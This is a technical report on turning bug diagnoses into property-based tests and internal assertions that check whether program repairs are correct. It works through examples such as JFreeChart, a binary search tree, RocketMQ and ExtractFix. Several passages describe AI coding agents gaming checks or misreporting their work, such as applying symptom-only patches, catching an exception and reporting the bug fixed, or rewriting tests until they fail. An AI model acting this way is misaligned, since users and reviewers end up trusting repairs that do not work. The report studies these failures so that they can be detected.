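# Property-based and invariant tests derived from a bug diagnosis to check repairs

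## Symptoms, causes and properties: the concepts needed

After a programmer finds the cause of a crash or wrong answer and changes the code, someone has to decide whether the change is right. The usual evidence is a test that replays the reported failure. If the test failed before the change and passes afterwards, the repair is considered done. AI coding agents, which use a language model to read a codebase, run commands and edit files on their own, rely on much the same evidence.

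A second source of evidence is the diagnosis, an account of which inputs trigger the bug and how the faulty code leads to the visible failure. It covers many more executions than the one in the bug report, and a programmer or a language model can turn it into an executable check that every correct repair has to pass. The check may be a condition inside the program on its internal state, or a separate test that runs the repaired code on many generated inputs.

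A patch can pass the test that reproduces a failure and still be wrong, as happened with a bug in JFreeChart, a Java charting library. Drawing a pie chart that had no dataset made the library throw an exception, a signal that interrupts a program's normal execution. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) discusses a patch for this bug produced by jKali, an automatic repair tool. The patch adds one line at the top of the `draw` method that makes it return immediately, which prevents the exception but also stops every chart from being drawn. The test for the reported failure passes because it builds a chart without a dataset, calls `draw` and checks only for an exception. An older test, for a chart with one missing value, passes for the same reason.

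The exception is the symptom, the visible part of a bug. The root cause is the faulty code or assumption that first makes the program's state wrong. jKali's patch is a symptom-only repair, which removes the visible failure but leaves the root cause, or the wrong behaviour, in place. A diagnosis would show that the bug affects only charts without a dataset, which implies that a chart with data must still appear after the repair. Replaying the original failure doesn't test this requirement, and jKali's patch violates it for any ordinary chart.

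### From fault to failure

Between root cause and symptom lies a chain of events, and it can break off at several points. Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of university lecture slides, traces it through a small function that should count the zeros in an array. In the Python language it looks like this:

```python
def num_zero(arr):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(arr)):   # fault: should start at 0
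        if arr[i] == 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The fault is the 1 in the source code, which is there whether or not the program runs. Running it produces an error, which in the technical sense is an incorrect internal state. Here the position `i` starts at 1, so the loop never reads the first element. A failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside. Given `[4, 6, 0]`, the function starts in the wrong place but still returns 1, the right answer, because the only zero is at the end. Given `[0, 4, 6]`, it returns 0 instead of 1, which is a failure.

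Four conditions must therefore hold for anyone to notice a bug. Execution must reach the fault (reachability), the fault must make the state wrong (infection), and the wrong state must carry through to the output (propagation). The tester must also look at the part of the output that is wrong, which Praphamontripong's slides list as revealability. JFreeChart's tests did not meet this last condition, because the drawing was missing after jKali's patch and no test checked for it.

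Terms vary, and Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* calls the fault a "defect" and the wrong state an "infection". It points out that later steps in a program can mask or correct an infection before it shows. But every failure can be traced back to an infection, every infection to a defect, and every defect to an input that made it run. The root cause is where the state first goes wrong, and the symptom appears at the end of this chain, sometimes millions of program states later.

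A patch can stop the symptom by breaking the chain at any point. Zeller's lecture slides *Fixing the Defect* give a crude example in which a function returns a wrong number for the input 17, and the programmer adds a line that overwrites the result whenever the input is 17. The equivalent for the zero counter would be a special case that returns 1 for `[0, 4, 6]`. This would remove the reported failure, but `[0, 5, 5]` would still give the wrong count. Zeller's rule is that before applying a fix, the programmer must understand how it breaks the chain and why it will prevent other failures as well as the reported one.

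A change that makes a failure go away has acted on a cause of it, but only in a weak sense. A cause is commonly defined as anything without which the effect would not have happened, and Zeller notes that by this definition the entire program is a cause of its own failure. The drawing routine in JFreeChart was likewise a cause of the exception. Zeller narrows the definition by looking for the smallest difference between the failing run and the closest alternative in which the failure does not occur. jKali's patch changes little text, but the original program drew everything except charts without data, and a program that draws nothing is far from the closest alternative to it.

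### Conditions on a program's state

A machine can check any of this only if someone writes down what a correct state looks like. An *invariant* is a condition on program state that should hold every time execution reaches a given point. In the zero counter, the invariant is that `count` equals the number of zeros before position `i` at the start of each pass through the loop. An *assertion* is a line of code that evaluates such a condition and stops the program if it is false, here `assert count == arr[:i].count(0)`.

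With this assertion at the top of the loop body, `[0, 4, 6]` fails on the first pass, well before the function returns the wrong answer. At that point `i` is 1 and `count` is 0, but there is already one zero before index `i`. For the one-element array `[0]`, the loop body and its assertion never run, so the function returns 0 without an error.

Conditions at the start and end of the function do not have this gap. A *precondition* must be true before the code runs (`arr is not None`), and a *postcondition* must be true after it runs (`result == arr.count(0)`). The postcondition catches `[0]` along with the rest, but it does not show where the state went wrong.

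The *Hoare triple*, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, combines the two as {I} P {O}. It means that if program P starts in a state where condition I holds, and P finishes, then O holds at the end. An example is {`arr` is a list of numbers} `num_zero` {the result equals the number of zeros in `arr`}. This triple is false for the faulty function and true for the corrected one. Because O must hold only if P finishes, the triple expresses only partial correctness. A program that loops forever satisfies every triple, so in practice a check on a repair also needs a time limit.

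*AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) presents a tool in which language-model agents turn a bug report into an executable diagnosis. In its triple, I describes the inputs that trigger the bug and O describes the visible fault, so the triple is true of the *buggy* program. For the zero counter, the triple would be {`arr` is non-empty and begins with 0} `num_zero` {the result is one less than the number of zeros}, and a correct repair must make it false. O can equally well describe the desired result, in which case a correct repair must make the triple true. The "fix property" is based on this second reading and pairs a condition on the triggering inputs (the "bug condition") with the result a repaired program must deliver.

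### How a property-based test runs

Proving a Hoare triple for all inputs takes formal verification, which is laborious for most real programs. Property-based testing samples instead. A *property* is an executable claim that for all inputs meeting some condition, some guarantee holds, and a *property-based test* checks it on many automatically generated inputs. Kang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a function that computes reciprocals. The version below, slightly condensed, uses Hypothesis, the Python library on which their tool runs:

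```python
from hypothesis import given, assume, strategies as st

@given(st.floats(allow_nan=False, allow_infinity=False))  # generator
def test_reciprocal(x):
    assume(x != 0)                                         # precondition
    assert abs(x * reciprocal(x) - 1.0) < 1e-9             # guarantee
```

The *generator* produces decimal numbers, excluding infinity and the special value for "not a number". The `assume` line discards zero, which has no reciprocal, and Hypothesis generates another input. The last line computes the reciprocal and checks that x times 1/x equals 1 within a small tolerance, because computers round decimal numbers. By default, Hypothesis continues until it has tried 100 valid inputs or found a *counterexample*, an input for which the assertion fails.

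Suppose the programmer wrote `1 // x`, which rounds the quotient down to a whole number. Hypothesis might first find 7318.25, for which the function returns 0. It then *shrinks* this input by rerunning the test on simpler and simpler inputs and keeping those that still fail. It reports the simplest failing input it can find, here most likely 2.0. For larger inputs, such as long lists or nested objects, shrinking often makes a puzzling mistake obvious.

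The test is also flawed for very small numbers. The true reciprocal of 10⁻³¹⁰, for example, exceeds the largest value that standard floating-point arithmetic can represent, so a function that simply returns `1 / x` gives infinity and the assertion fails. A person has to decide whether the function has a bug or the precondition allows too many inputs. Hypothesis deliberately tries extreme values, so it is quite likely to trigger this failure.

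A pass, on the other hand, means only that the search found no failing input. If a generator fills arrays with whole numbers drawn evenly from a range of a million, about one array in a million begins with zero, and 100 tries will almost certainly miss the bug in `num_zero`. If a diagnosis shows that arrays beginning with zero trigger the bug, a tester can restrict the generator to those arrays.

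The method goes back to *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool for testing Haskell programs. Programmers wrote properties as ordinary Haskell functions, and the tool ran them on random inputs. It already let users define their own generators for cases where purely random data was unsuitable.

### Plausible patches and correct patches

In research on automatic repair, a patch is *plausible* if the patched program passes the available tests, and *correct*, as Xiong and colleagues define it, if it fixes the bug and changes nothing else. Because every test suite is finite, a plausible patch may still be wrong on inputs that no test contains, or in parts of the output that no test examines. *Decided or Open?* (2026) explains that a failed test shows that a patch is wrong, unless the test is unreliable or the build is broken, while a passed test shows little. Developers also usually write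 tests to confirm their own patch, and *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests were never meant to distinguish all possible correct patches from all possible incorrect ones.

The gap remains wide for recent models. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. Language-model auditors then wrote new tests for each passing patch, and a new test counted only if the model's patch failed it and the developers' patch passed it. The audit reduced the pass rate to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the plausible patches failed at least one new test. Some of these patches may still be correct. The developers' patch is the *oracle* here, which determines whether an observed behaviour is right, and Wu, Feng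 and colleagues (2026) caution in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that reference code also contains incidental choices that a good alternative may make differently.

### More inputs, or a stricter demand on the result

A test that replays a failure consists of an input and a condition the output must meet. Either can be too weak, and strengthening one does not fix a weakness in the other.

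In the JFreeChart case, the property required only that no exception be thrown, which was too weak. jKali's patch makes the method return immediately, so it would pass even if a tester generated ten thousand charts without a dataset. To expose the patch, the property must check the drawing itself.

Xiong and colleagues describe the opposite case, in a Java method that replaces strings within a text. The method threw an exception when its list of search terms or its list of replacements contained an empty entry. The correct repair skips such entries. The tool Nopol instead produced a patch that runs or skips a whole loop depending on a parameter, `repeat`. This parameter happened to be true in every test that had passed before the patch and false in every test that had failed, and the failing tests happened to contain no entries that needed the loop. The patched program gave correct output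 on every existing test, so new inputs, rather than a closer look at those outputs, were needed to expose the fault.

In a similar example from Django, a Python web framework, the task was to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The existing test checked that the password exactly matched the expected value, but it used only text passwords. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that passed this test without converting the password to text. A test with a password of another type rejects them.

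The two remedies differ considerably in the effort they take. A machine can generate thousands of inputs, but it cannot in general work out the right output for each, which software testers call the oracle problem. Without a formal specification, in Zeller's phrase, "there are no errors, only surprises". A few requirements apply to any program, above all that it should not crash, but a symptom-only repair of a crash is sure to meet these. The easy way to generalise a crash report is to run many inputs and check only that nothing crashes. This test looks thorough, but symptom-only repairs pass it.

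Kang and colleagues had this problem with their own property-based tests. They examined 140 wrong patches that the tests had accepted, and in 53 cases the test checked only for an exception, so any patch that removed the exception passed. A diagnosis can help with choosing both the inputs and the expected value. Its description of the trigger shows which inputs to generate, and its description of how the state goes wrong often implies what the correct value would have been. However, a diagnosis that describes only the wrong behaviour does not establish the correct value.

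Each remedy can also cause errors. A check makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a wrong patch and a *false rejection* when it fails a correct one. A stricter demand reduces false acceptances but produces false rejections if it requires something the program never had to do. Testing more inputs can also produce false rejections if the generator includes inputs for which the demand does not hold, as it did with the reciprocal of 10⁻³¹⁰.

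## Turning a diagnosis into a property

A diagnosis contains most of what a stricter test needs, but in prose that no machine can check. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, has a workflow for turning a diagnosis into executable properties. *The bug fix paradox*, an undated article from Kiro, calls the method "property-aware code evolution". Before anyone edits the program, the developer and the tool specify the bug condition, the required result and a hypothesis about the cause. They use the hypothesis to predict how a test will fail while the bug is still there.

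The method is a response to AI agents' habit of coding defensively. Kiro's developers claim that agents add guard clauses and defensive error handling nearly twice as often as people do. An agent tends to add a null check where a programmer would ask why the value is null, and this often fixes only the symptom. The developers also argue that an agent without a written record of the bug's boundary reinterprets that boundary at every step and drifts from the original request.

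### The bug condition

Kiro's worked example is a crash in a binary search tree, a structure that stores keys in linked nodes. All keys in a node's left subtree are smaller than the node's own key, and all keys in its right subtree are larger. To delete a node with two children, a program typically finds the next larger key, copies it into the node and removes it from its old place. The next larger key is always the smallest one in the right subtree. A minimal Python version with the fault from Kiro's example looks like this:

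```python
def _find_min(node):
    while node.left is not None:
        node = node.left
    return node

def delete(node, key):
    if node is None:
        return None
    if key < node.key:
        node.left = delete(node.left, key)
    elif key > node.key:
        node.right = delete(node.right, key)
    elif node.left is None:
        return node.right
    elif node.right is None:
        return node.left
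    else:                                        # two children
        successor = _find_min(node.right.left)   # fault: should be node.right
        node.key = successor.key
        node.right = delete(node.right, successor.key)
    return node
```

Whether the faulty line does any harm depends on the shape of the tree:

```
    5              5
   / \            / \
  3   7          3   7
                    /
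                   6
```

Deleting 5 from the tree on the left crashes the program. The right child, 7, has no left subtree, so `node.right.left` is `None` (Python's null value) and `_find_min` has no node to start from. Deleting 5 from the tree on the right works, although the same wrong line runs. The search starts at 6, one step too far down, but still ends at the correct node because the smallest key in the right subtree is to the left of 7.

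This comparison gives the bug condition, C, which holds when the node to be deleted has two children and `node.right.left` is `None`. C is exact here, since every deletion that satisfies it crashes and every other deletion works.

A less careful diagnosis could make C too narrow or too broad. If C covered only the reported case, deleting 5 from the three-key tree, thousands of other crashing trees would count as working, and a test that protects existing behaviour would require them to keep crashing. If C covered every node with two children, it would include deletions that already work. A repair could then change how those deletions behave without breaking the rule that behaviour outside C must stay the same.

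### The postcondition

C identifies the inputs that trigger the bug, and the postcondition, P, states what the program should do with them. For the tree, Kiro's P requires that `delete` does not crash, that it removes the node, and that the keys remain in search-tree order. Without P, an agent could catch the exception by wrapping the faulty call in a `try`/`except` block and report the bug as fixed. P as worded does not require the other keys to survive the deletion, which is a weakness when judging candidate repairs.

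P cannot come from the program's present behaviour, because inside C that behaviour is wrong. In *PROGRESS*, Mo, Ulfat and colleagues (2026) planted 562 small faults in Java libraries and ran EvoSuite on the faulty code. EvoSuite generates tests by running a program and recording the results as expected values. Its tests detected none of the faults, because they had recorded the faulty results as correct. Executable properties that Claude Opus 4.8 had written from documentation and code detected 328, or 58%. EvoSuite was almost certain to detect none in this set-up, so the comparison is little evidence of the properties' quality, but it does show that the expected result needs a source independent of the faulty behaviour. For the tree, that source is the definition of a search tree. For other programs, it may be the documentation, the bug report or a developer's knowledge.

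### Two properties and a prediction

C and P combine into the fix property, C ⟹ P: if an input satisfies C, the repaired code must satisfy P. The preservation property covers all remaining inputs: if an input does not satisfy C, the repaired code must behave as the original did. For the tree, these inputs include deletions of leaves, of nodes with one child, and of nodes with two children where `node.right.left` exists. Here the old program's output can serve as the expected value, because the diagnosis implies that it was right. Kiro runs the old code on such inputs, records what it does and turns the record into tests. (Later parts of the report compare ways of doing this.)

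In Kiro, this division starts in ordinary language. *Bugfix Specs*, a documentation page that Amazon last updated in August 2026, describes a file with three kinds of statement: what the system does wrongly under a given condition, what it shall do instead, and what it shall continue to do. Kiro then reads the code, proposes C, P and a cause, and shows them to the developer. It has not yet written tests or a patch, so correcting a misplaced boundary takes little work.

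The causal hypothesis for the tree is that `delete` passes `node.right.left` to `_find_min` when it should pass `node.right`. Whenever C holds, the argument is `None`. `_find_min` first reads `node.left`, and because `None` has no such attribute, Python must raise an `AttributeError`. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a test will fail, where the failure will occur, and what type it will be.

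A Hypothesis test of the fix property could look like this, with short helper functions that build a tree, find a node and list the keys from left to right:

```python
from hypothesis import given, assume, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=3, unique=True), st.data())
def test_fix_property(keys, data):
    target = data.draw(st.sampled_from(keys))
    root = build(keys)                          # insert in list order
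    node = find(root, target)
    assume(node.left is not None
           and node.right is not None
           and node.right.left is None)         # C
    remaining = in_order(delete(root, target))  # P: no crash
    assert target not in remaining              # P: node removed
    assert all(a < b for a, b in
               zip(remaining, remaining[1:]))   # P: order kept
```

On the faulty code, the test should stop inside `delete` with the predicted `AttributeError`, before it reaches either assertion. After the repair, the assertions fail if the patch avoids the exception but leaves the node in place or puts the keys in the wrong order.

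### A bug that triggers every time

C can describe a common case. Kiro's second example is a memory leak in Apache RocketMQ, which passes messages between programs. A component called `HeartbeatSyncer` keeps a map of connected consumers, the programs that receive messages. It adds an entry when a consumer registers and should remove the entry when the consumer unregisters. However, it inserts the entry under a key that begins with the name of the consumer's group, then tries to remove it using a key without that prefix. The keys never match, so no entry ever leaves the map.

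C therefore covers every valid unregister event, that is, any event whose arguments are present and contain a `ClientChannelInfo` object, which describes the connection. A bug that occurs this often can still go unnoticed, because Java does not treat removing a missing key from a map as an error. The visible symptom is slowly growing memory use, which is awkward to test. The diagnosis allows a more direct postcondition, which is that after a consumer has registered and unregistered, its entry is no longer in the map. The unrepaired code should fail this assertion without throwing an exception of its own.

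The test input must include the registration. An unregister event for a consumer that never registered also satisfies C as worded, but the faulty code then leaves the map in the correct state because there is nothing to remove. A generator that produced only isolated unregister events would miss the bug. For programs that keep state between calls, an input is a sequence of events, and C has to describe the whole sequence.

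The repair is again a single line, and most of the work here is preserving existing behavior. Kiro's developers count five paths through the same event handler, including events with no arguments, events with arguments of another type, and consumers that register in several groups. Kiro writes a preservation test for each scenario outside C before it changes the code.

### Reading the result on the unrepaired program

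Kiro first runs all of its tests on the unrepaired code, where preservation tests should pass and fix-property tests should fail. When the tests are sound, the results can follow this pattern almost without exception. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) pairs each of 200 bugs from 200 open-source web applications with a test of the broken behaviour and a test of behaviour that must survive. Two AI verifiers ran these tests in a browser. On the buggy versions, the tests of broken behaviour passed in less than 1% of cases and the preservation tests in more than 99%. With the developers' repair in place, both kinds passed more than 99% of the time. However, the researchers had reproduced every bug by hand and walked through both tests, while an agent in the middle of a repair has no such assurance that its tests are sound.

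**If the test fails as predicted**, with an `AttributeError` at `node.left` inside `_find_min`, this confirms that the code crashes on an input in C and by the route the hypothesis describes. It does not confirm that the code crashes on every input in C, since a property-based test fails on a single counterexample. A reversed test can check this on the old code by requiring an `AttributeError` for every generated input that satisfies C. If the code does not crash on one of these inputs, C is too broad. The reversed test would express the kind of Hoare triple that AutoCodeSherpa uses, which is true of the buggy program.

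A correct prediction can also support more than one diagnosis. An agent that blames `_find_min` for not handling an empty tree would predict the same exception on the same line as an agent that blames the caller for passing one, but it would repair a different function. Choosing between the diagnoses requires deciding what `_find_min` should accept. An empty tree has no smallest key, so the mistake is more likely in the caller.

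**The test fails for another reason.** Kiro treats an unexpected failure as refuting the hypothesis, and has to analyse the bug again before writing a repair. But the test itself may be broken. A misspelled attribute in a helper function also causes an `AttributeError`, so both the location and the type of the failure have to match the prediction.

Broken tests are common in practice, at least from weaker models. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, studied 994 tests that two tools had written to reproduce reported Python bugs, and found that 435 were not valid reproductions. An error in the test environment stopped 120 of these before they ran, and 101 used a library wrongly. Only 19 failures came from misunderstanding what the issue required. These were ordinary single-example tests, written with two small models,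 GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. One tool's failure rate fell from 91.8% with GPT-4o-mini to 39.2% with GPT-5-mini, so current frontier models probably do better still. Even so, an unexpected error is a reason to examine the test before abandoning the diagnosis.

A language model can judge whether a test failure matches the reported bug, but not reliably. *Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs a generated test on the unfixed program and asks a model whether any failure matches the issue report. If none does, the tool revises the test and tries again, up to 20 times. Using GPT-4o-mini, it produced a test that failed before the developers' patch and passed after it for 84 of 276 issues. In three of the eleven issues from Sphinx, a documentation generator, the generated test failed on an assertion both before and after the patch. For at least one of these,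 the model had judged the failure a direct match for the issue. Writing down the expected failure in advance leaves less room for this error, because much of the judgement becomes a comparison of exception types and line numbers. None of these studies measured how much this helps.

**If the test does not fail,** Kiro again treats the hypothesis as refuted. Nashid and colleagues instead assume that the bug exists and have the model rewrite the passing test until it fails. Either interpretation can be wrong, because the diagnosis may be mistaken, the generator may have produced no input that satisfies C, or P may be too weak to detect the wrong behaviour. Rewriting the test fixes the last two problems, but it can also lead the model to invent a requirement that the correct program would violate.

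Counting the generated inputs that satisfy C is useful because, if there are none, the test has not checked the hypothesis. The `assume` line in the tree test makes a separate count unnecessary, since Hypothesis reports an error when it cannot find any input that meets the assumption. A normal pass would therefore mean that `delete` had satisfied P on trees where the diagnosis predicts a crash, and the diagnosis would have to be rejected.

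### Generators that reach the bug condition

Whether random inputs reach C is partly a matter of arithmetic. If one random input satisfies C with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the keys 1, 2 and 3 are inserted into a tree in random order and the test deletes one of them at random. A node has two children only when 2 is at the top, which happens in two of the six possible orders, 2-1-3 and 2-3-1. The test then deletes 2 with probability 1/3, so p, the probability that a random input triggers the bug, is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The probability that 100 such inputs all miss the bug is (8/9)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 130,000. In larger random trees, p is slightly higher, at around 14%, so random testing finds this bug easily.

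At p = 1/1000, 100 inputs all miss about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 3,000 inputs. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p inputs, which soon becomes impractical if each one has to start a database or load a large file.

Hypothesis does not draw its inputs independently, so the formula is only a rough guide. Hypothesis' documentation page *Domain and distribution* lists several departures from plain random choice. The library favours the ends of number ranges, picks up interesting-looking constants from the source code, and replays earlier inputs after copying one part over another. Copying helps with bugs that occur only when two fields have the same value, which independent draws almost never produce. MacIver (2015), the library's original author, illustrates the underlying problem in *On the new data generation in hypothesis* by asking how a conventional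 generator would ever produce a list of more than 100 decimal numbers that all have the same sign. If each sign is a fair coin toss, the probability that 100 numbers share a sign is about 1.6 in 10³⁰.

When C is rare, a tester can restrict the generator to inputs that satisfy it, as with the arrays that begin with zero. For the tree, the generator can insert the key to be deleted first and the next larger key second:

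```python
@st.composite
def case_in_C(draw):
    keys = sorted(draw(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=3, unique=True)))
    i = draw(st.integers(1, len(keys) - 2))
    rest = draw(st.permutations(keys[:i] + keys[i+2:]))
    return [keys[i], keys[i+1]] + rest, keys[i]   # insertion order, target
```

The second key becomes the right child of the first. No other key lies between the two, so this child has no left subtree. At least one of the remaining keys is smaller than the target and ends up on its left. Every generated case therefore satisfies C, and p is 1. The `assume` version, by contrast, might fail even on correctly repaired code, because Hypothesis stops with an error when a filter rejects too many inputs, and a condition that only one input in nine meets can be enough to cause that.

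The drawback is less variety, because the node to be deleted is always at the top of the tree. A repair that broke deletion further down would pass. Hypothesis' documentation recommends the most general generator that is fast enough, because limits on the size or variety of inputs can easily exclude those that trigger a bug. After a diagnosis, the known trigger should have its own generator, but a second test should still draw from all trees.

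Writing such a generator for complicated objects can take detailed knowledge of the program. Targeted testing in the Hypothesis library can do some of this work through search. The programmer's code scores how promising each input is, and the library looks for inputs that raise the score. The Hypothesis documentation warns that computing the score may take more time than it saves and that a badly chosen score can lead the search away from the bug.

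*PROGRESS* applies a similar idea to preconditions in Java. It scores each candidate test by how many of a property's preconditions the test meets before the first one fails, then mutates and recombines the best candidates. Lower scores are better. With three preconditions, a test that meets none scores 4, a test that meets all three without violating the property scores 1, and a test that violates the property scores 0. The search can therefore build on inputs that nearly meet the preconditions, which ordinary filtering would discard.

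Mo and colleagues compared this search with jqwik, a standard property-based testing library for Java, on 150 properties with hard preconditions. Each tool had three minutes per property. *PROGRESS* met all preconditions for 70 properties, while jqwik met the first precondition for 19 and all preconditions for 18. The sample favours *PROGRESS* because it includes only properties for which jqwik needed more than ten attempts to meet the first precondition. Even so, *PROGRESS* failed to meet the preconditions of the other 80 properties.

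One of the properties applied only to data objects with a field called "name". jqwik's generator gave each object one random field, and none of its 1,000 attempts produced that name, while the search produced 5,100 suitable objects. A programmer who knew about the field could have added it to the generator in one line, and a diagnosis often supplies this kind of knowledge. In another case, the inputs were a list of column names and a text in table format that had to yield at least one row, and neither tool produced a suitable pair.

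Faults with narrow triggers were also hard to catch in the experiment with planted faults. The properties caught 71% of the faults that reversed a condition but only 20% of those that shifted a boundary, for example from "at least zero" to "more than zero". A shifted boundary may change the result for a single value, which a test of a general property can easily miss but a diagnosis of the bug would name.

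### Limits and evidence

Kiro's developers recommend the method for logic errors, edge cases, exceptions and faulty data handling, where the expected behaviour depends on inputs and outputs. It is harder to apply to performance problems and to race conditions, where the result depends on the timing of parallel operations. The same input may fail on one run and pass on the next, so C cannot be a condition on the input alone, and P may have to describe the order of events over time. The developers call how to write testable properties for such bugs "an open question".

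The evidence for the workflow as a whole comes from the vendor's own account, which gives two successful examples but no success rate, no failed cases and no comparison with an agent that repairs the same bugs without the method. No independent evaluation of the bugfix workflow appears to have been published. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), an independent census of specification files for AI coding tools, counted 98,574 Kiro artifacts, which measures use rather than the correctness of repairs. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) cites the software writer Böckeler, who found that Kiro had turned a minor bug into sixteen acceptance criteria. Amazon recommends the workflow mainly for complex bugs and critical code, and a one-line mistake may not justify the effort.

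There is controlled evidence that one part of this approach, stating the diagnosis, helps repair. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) compared passing and failing runs of a program and listed, in order of execution, the conditions that set the failing runs apart. They added this list to the issue text and gave it to five repair agents on 300 Python issues. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents resolved 70.9% of the issues when they had the list and 48.5% when they did not. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5, the shares were 56.1% and 31.2%. The improvement depended on the content of the diagnosis, since a list from an unrelated issue did not help, and shuffling the list or reducing it to code locations removed most of the benefit.

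Smytzek and colleagues derived the lists from the developers' tests, which also decide whether an issue counts as resolved, so the lists may have given the agents some information about the grading and inflated the measured benefit of the diagnosis. This cannot fully explain the gains, because the agent that could already run those tests gained the most. The listed conditions separate failing runs from passing ones, but the researchers did not alter the program's state to check whether removing a condition would prevent the failure. They also gave the agents the diagnosis as text, so the experiment does not measure how turning it into an executable property affects repairs.

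## Placing the check inside the program: assertions and constraints at the cause

A diagnosis also identifies where the program's state first goes wrong, and a programmer can put an executable check there. An assertion at that point can catch a wrong state even if it never reaches the output. The properties discussed so far miss such states because they mostly examine results after a function has finished.

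The difference is easy to see in C, which doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of an array. If a program copies 65 bytes into a 64-byte buffer, the extra byte may land in unused memory and leave the output correct. With another compiler, the same byte may overwrite a neighbouring variable. An assertion that the length is at most 64 fails in both cases. Internal checks also help when the right output is hard to work out. A programmer who can't predict every pixel of a decoded image may still know that its width must not be zero.

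A check inside the program depends on details of the code. A repair may rename a variable or delete the line that the assertion refers to, and someone then has to rewrite the assertion. Some conditions also need information that the program doesn't store. A C pointer, for example, doesn't include the size of the memory it points to, so tools that check memory bounds have to add that information. The most serious drawback is that an assertion can accept one way of repairing a bug and reject others that are equally correct.

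### From the crash back to the header check

ExtractFix, a repair tool for C programs published in 2021, derives an internal condition from a crash. It then constructs a patch that meets this condition, an approach that Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) call semantic repair. Search-based tools instead try edits until the tests pass.

*Presentation* (Nazir and Pinzger, 2022) outlines how ExtractFix works. ExtractFix compiles the program with a sanitizer, which inserts checks around risky operations, and runs an input that triggers the bug. The sanitizer stops the program and reports the crash location and the condition that the program violated there, called the *crash-free constraint*. ExtractFix then analyses how control and data flow through the program to find possible patch locations. It carries the constraint to each location and constructs a patch that satisfies it.

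The constraint depends on the kind of operation that failed. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Agent That Debugs*, list the templates they took over from ExtractFix, which amount to the following:

| Operation | Crash-free constraint |
|---|---|
| Access through a pointer `p` | `p` is not null, and the whole value lies within the allocated memory |
| `a / b` | `b` is not zero |
| Arithmetic on `a` and `b` | the result fits the number type |
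| `memcpy(p, q, s)` | the two regions of `s` bytes do not overlap |
| `assert(C)` | `C` is true |

An example shows why the location of a check matters. The function below receives a packet whose header contains the packet's total length, `hdr`, including the four bytes of the header. All numbers are unsigned 32-bit integers, which cannot be negative.

```c
int read_packet(const uint8_t *in, uint32_t hdr) {
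    uint8_t buf[64];
    if (hdr == 0) return -1;      // header check, too weak
    uint32_t len = hdr - 4;       // length without the header
    memcpy(buf, in + 4, len);     // crash location
    return process(buf, len);
}
```

The copy overflows the buffer when `len` exceeds 64, so the crash-free constraint at the copy is `len` ≤ 64. To carry it back over the subtraction, one replaces `len` by the expression assigned to it, which gives `hdr` − 4 ≤ 64. In ordinary arithmetic, this means `hdr` ≤ 68. But unsigned numbers wrap around at zero, so 2 − 4 gives 4,294,967,294. The condition therefore fails for 0, 1, 2 and 3 as well, and the full result as a Hoare triple is

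{4 ≤ `hdr` ≤ 68} `len = hdr - 4` {`len` ≤ 64}.

The condition on the left is the *weakest precondition*, which admits exactly the values of `hdr` for which the copy is safe. If the check ignores the wraparound and only requires `hdr` ≤ 68, the program will still crash when `hdr` is 1, 2 or 3.

The natural repair is to strengthen the header check so that it returns −1 whenever `hdr` is below 4 or above 68. A symptom-only repair would clamp the length just before the copy, with `if (len > 64) len = 64;`. The clamp satisfies the constraint at the crash location for every input, but the program then accepts a packet with `hdr` = 2, whose stated length is shorter than its own header. It copies 64 bytes, and if the packet is shorter than that, the copy includes whatever follows it in memory. An assertion of 4 ≤ `hdr` ≤ 68 before the subtraction fails on this packet, which shows that the clamp leaves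 the cause unfixed.

The same assertion also rejects a correct repair. A programmer might leave the header check alone and add `if (len > 64) return -1;` after the subtraction. For `hdr` = 2, `len` is enormous and the function returns −1, as it should. This version returns the same result as the strengthened header check for all 2³² values of `hdr`, but an assertion before the subtraction fails before the new check runs. The table compares four repairs under three assertions and one test of the return value.

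| Repair | `len` ≤ 64, at the copy | 4 ≤ `hdr` ≤ 68, before the subtraction | 4 ≤ `hdr` ≤ 68, at the copy | Returns −1 for all other `hdr` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the header check | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Clamp `len` to 64 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Reject `len` > 64 after the subtraction | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Reject `hdr` < 4, then allocate `len` bytes | fail | fail | fail | fail |

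Moving the assertion to the copy while keeping the condition on `hdr` avoids the false rejection in the third row. Any repair that rejects bad packets has done so before execution reaches the copy, and the assertion can still detect the clamp from the original header value. The test of the return value works equally well here, and it would still work after a complete rewrite of the function. An internal check is worth adding mainly when there is no such simple output to test.

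In the last row, the lower limit of 4 comes from the packet format, but the upper limit of 68 comes only from the size of the old buffer. If the format allows longer packets, allocating a larger buffer is a correct repair, and all four checks wrongly reject it. A better assertion at the copy would require `hdr` to be at least 4, `len` to equal `hdr` − 4, and `len` to fit the buffer's actual size. A constraint taken from the crash alone can't distinguish the two limits, because both are needed to prevent the overflow.

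To expose a faulty repair, an assertion also needs inputs that violate it. Suppose the bug report contains a packet with `hdr` = 100 and an agent adds only `if (hdr > 68) return -1;`. Replaying that packet no longer triggers the assertion, but a packet with `hdr` = 1, 2 or 3 still would. A generator that draws 32-bit numbers uniformly would almost never produce those values, so it has to favour values near the limits, 4 and 68.

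### How well constraint-based repair works

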